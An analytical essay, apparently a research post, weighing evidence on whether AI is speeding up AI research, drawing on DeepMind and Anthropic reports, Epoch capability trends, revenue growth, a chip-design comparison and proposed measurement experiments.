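Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration when it looked for one in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

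Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, gave a different impression in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because AI could contribute a great deal to each new model while the pace stays the same, if research is getting harder or if AI is doing work that people used to do. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. Still, the October report rests on measurements, and a general remark in an interview is not a good reason to set them aside.

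The difference between the two companies might be real, since Anthropic's staff may rely on AI more heavily. It might also come from how each company measures capability. Neither has published enough for anyone to repeat the other's analysis on its data.

The industry-wide trend doesn't show clearly whether AI has sped up AI research. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. A few more results like this would amount to a clear acceleration, but a single one could easily be chance.

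Growth in an industry-wide total can also speed up when no company's growth does. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since it had been growing about tenfold a year all along.

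### A familiar pattern, with one difference

Most of this is unsurprising given the history of chip design. The number of logic gates each designer completed rose 31-fold between 1990 and 2003, while the pace of Moore's law stayed roughly constant. At Anthropic, code per engineer has risen more than 45-fold, but the pace of progress has at most tripled and may hardly have changed. Scientists with more ideas than they can test and engineers with more code than they can review are in much the same position as drug companies were after mass screening.

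Design software, compilers and machine-learning libraries never visibly changed the pace of progress in their fields, although they may have kept it from slowing. If METR is right, AI has changed the pace of its own field within about a year, while people still led most of the research. That would be the first sign in these cases of a tool measurably speeding up the production of its own successor.

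### Telling a one-off gain from sustained acceleration

A doubled pace doesn't by itself show sustained acceleration, because a one-off improvement in research methods would also double the pace for a while. The idea production function shows how soon that boost should fade. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, research effort keeps growing on its old trend, and a new tool doubles the pace overnight and then never improves. The table shows the pace relative to the old one for two values of the difficulty parameter β used earlier.

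| Time after the new tool | Pace if β = 1 | Pace if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.3 |

In the economy-wide example, a one-off gain took decades to fade. Here it fades within a few years, because software improves so quickly that research soon becomes harder. If Anthropic's pace is still double the old one in late 2028, better AI or faster growth in chips and staff must have kept adding to its research effort. If the pace has risen well beyond double without faster growth in chips and staff, the loop is probably accelerating. A single year of data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

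Forecasters also need to agree on what is speeding up. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration in terms of growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently. Effective compute also rises when a company buys more chips, so to isolate software progress, companies would have to report how much computing power they need each year to reach the same score.

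The timing of improvements could help separate the explanations for Anthropic's speed-up. Greater size or a better training method raises the score of the first model that has it. AI's help with research can appear only in later models, after researchers have worked with the new system for some months, and dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long. Companies would need to publish each model's score, the computing power used to develop it and the date it entered internal use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes tracking the number of researchers, how they spend their time and how a company divides its computing power. It suggests that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or officials.

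The most informative measurement would be an experiment in which an AI company gave some of its research teams last year's models for a few months, kept everyone's computing budget the same, and compared how much each team improved the software. Yudkowsky could only guess how much older computers would slow Intel's engineers, but an AI company could run this test. Shared code and ideas would blur the comparison, and researchers might object, as METR's developers did. If the company repeated the trial every year and the gap between old and new models kept widening, it would have more direct evidence than a benchmark trend that AI's contribution was growing.
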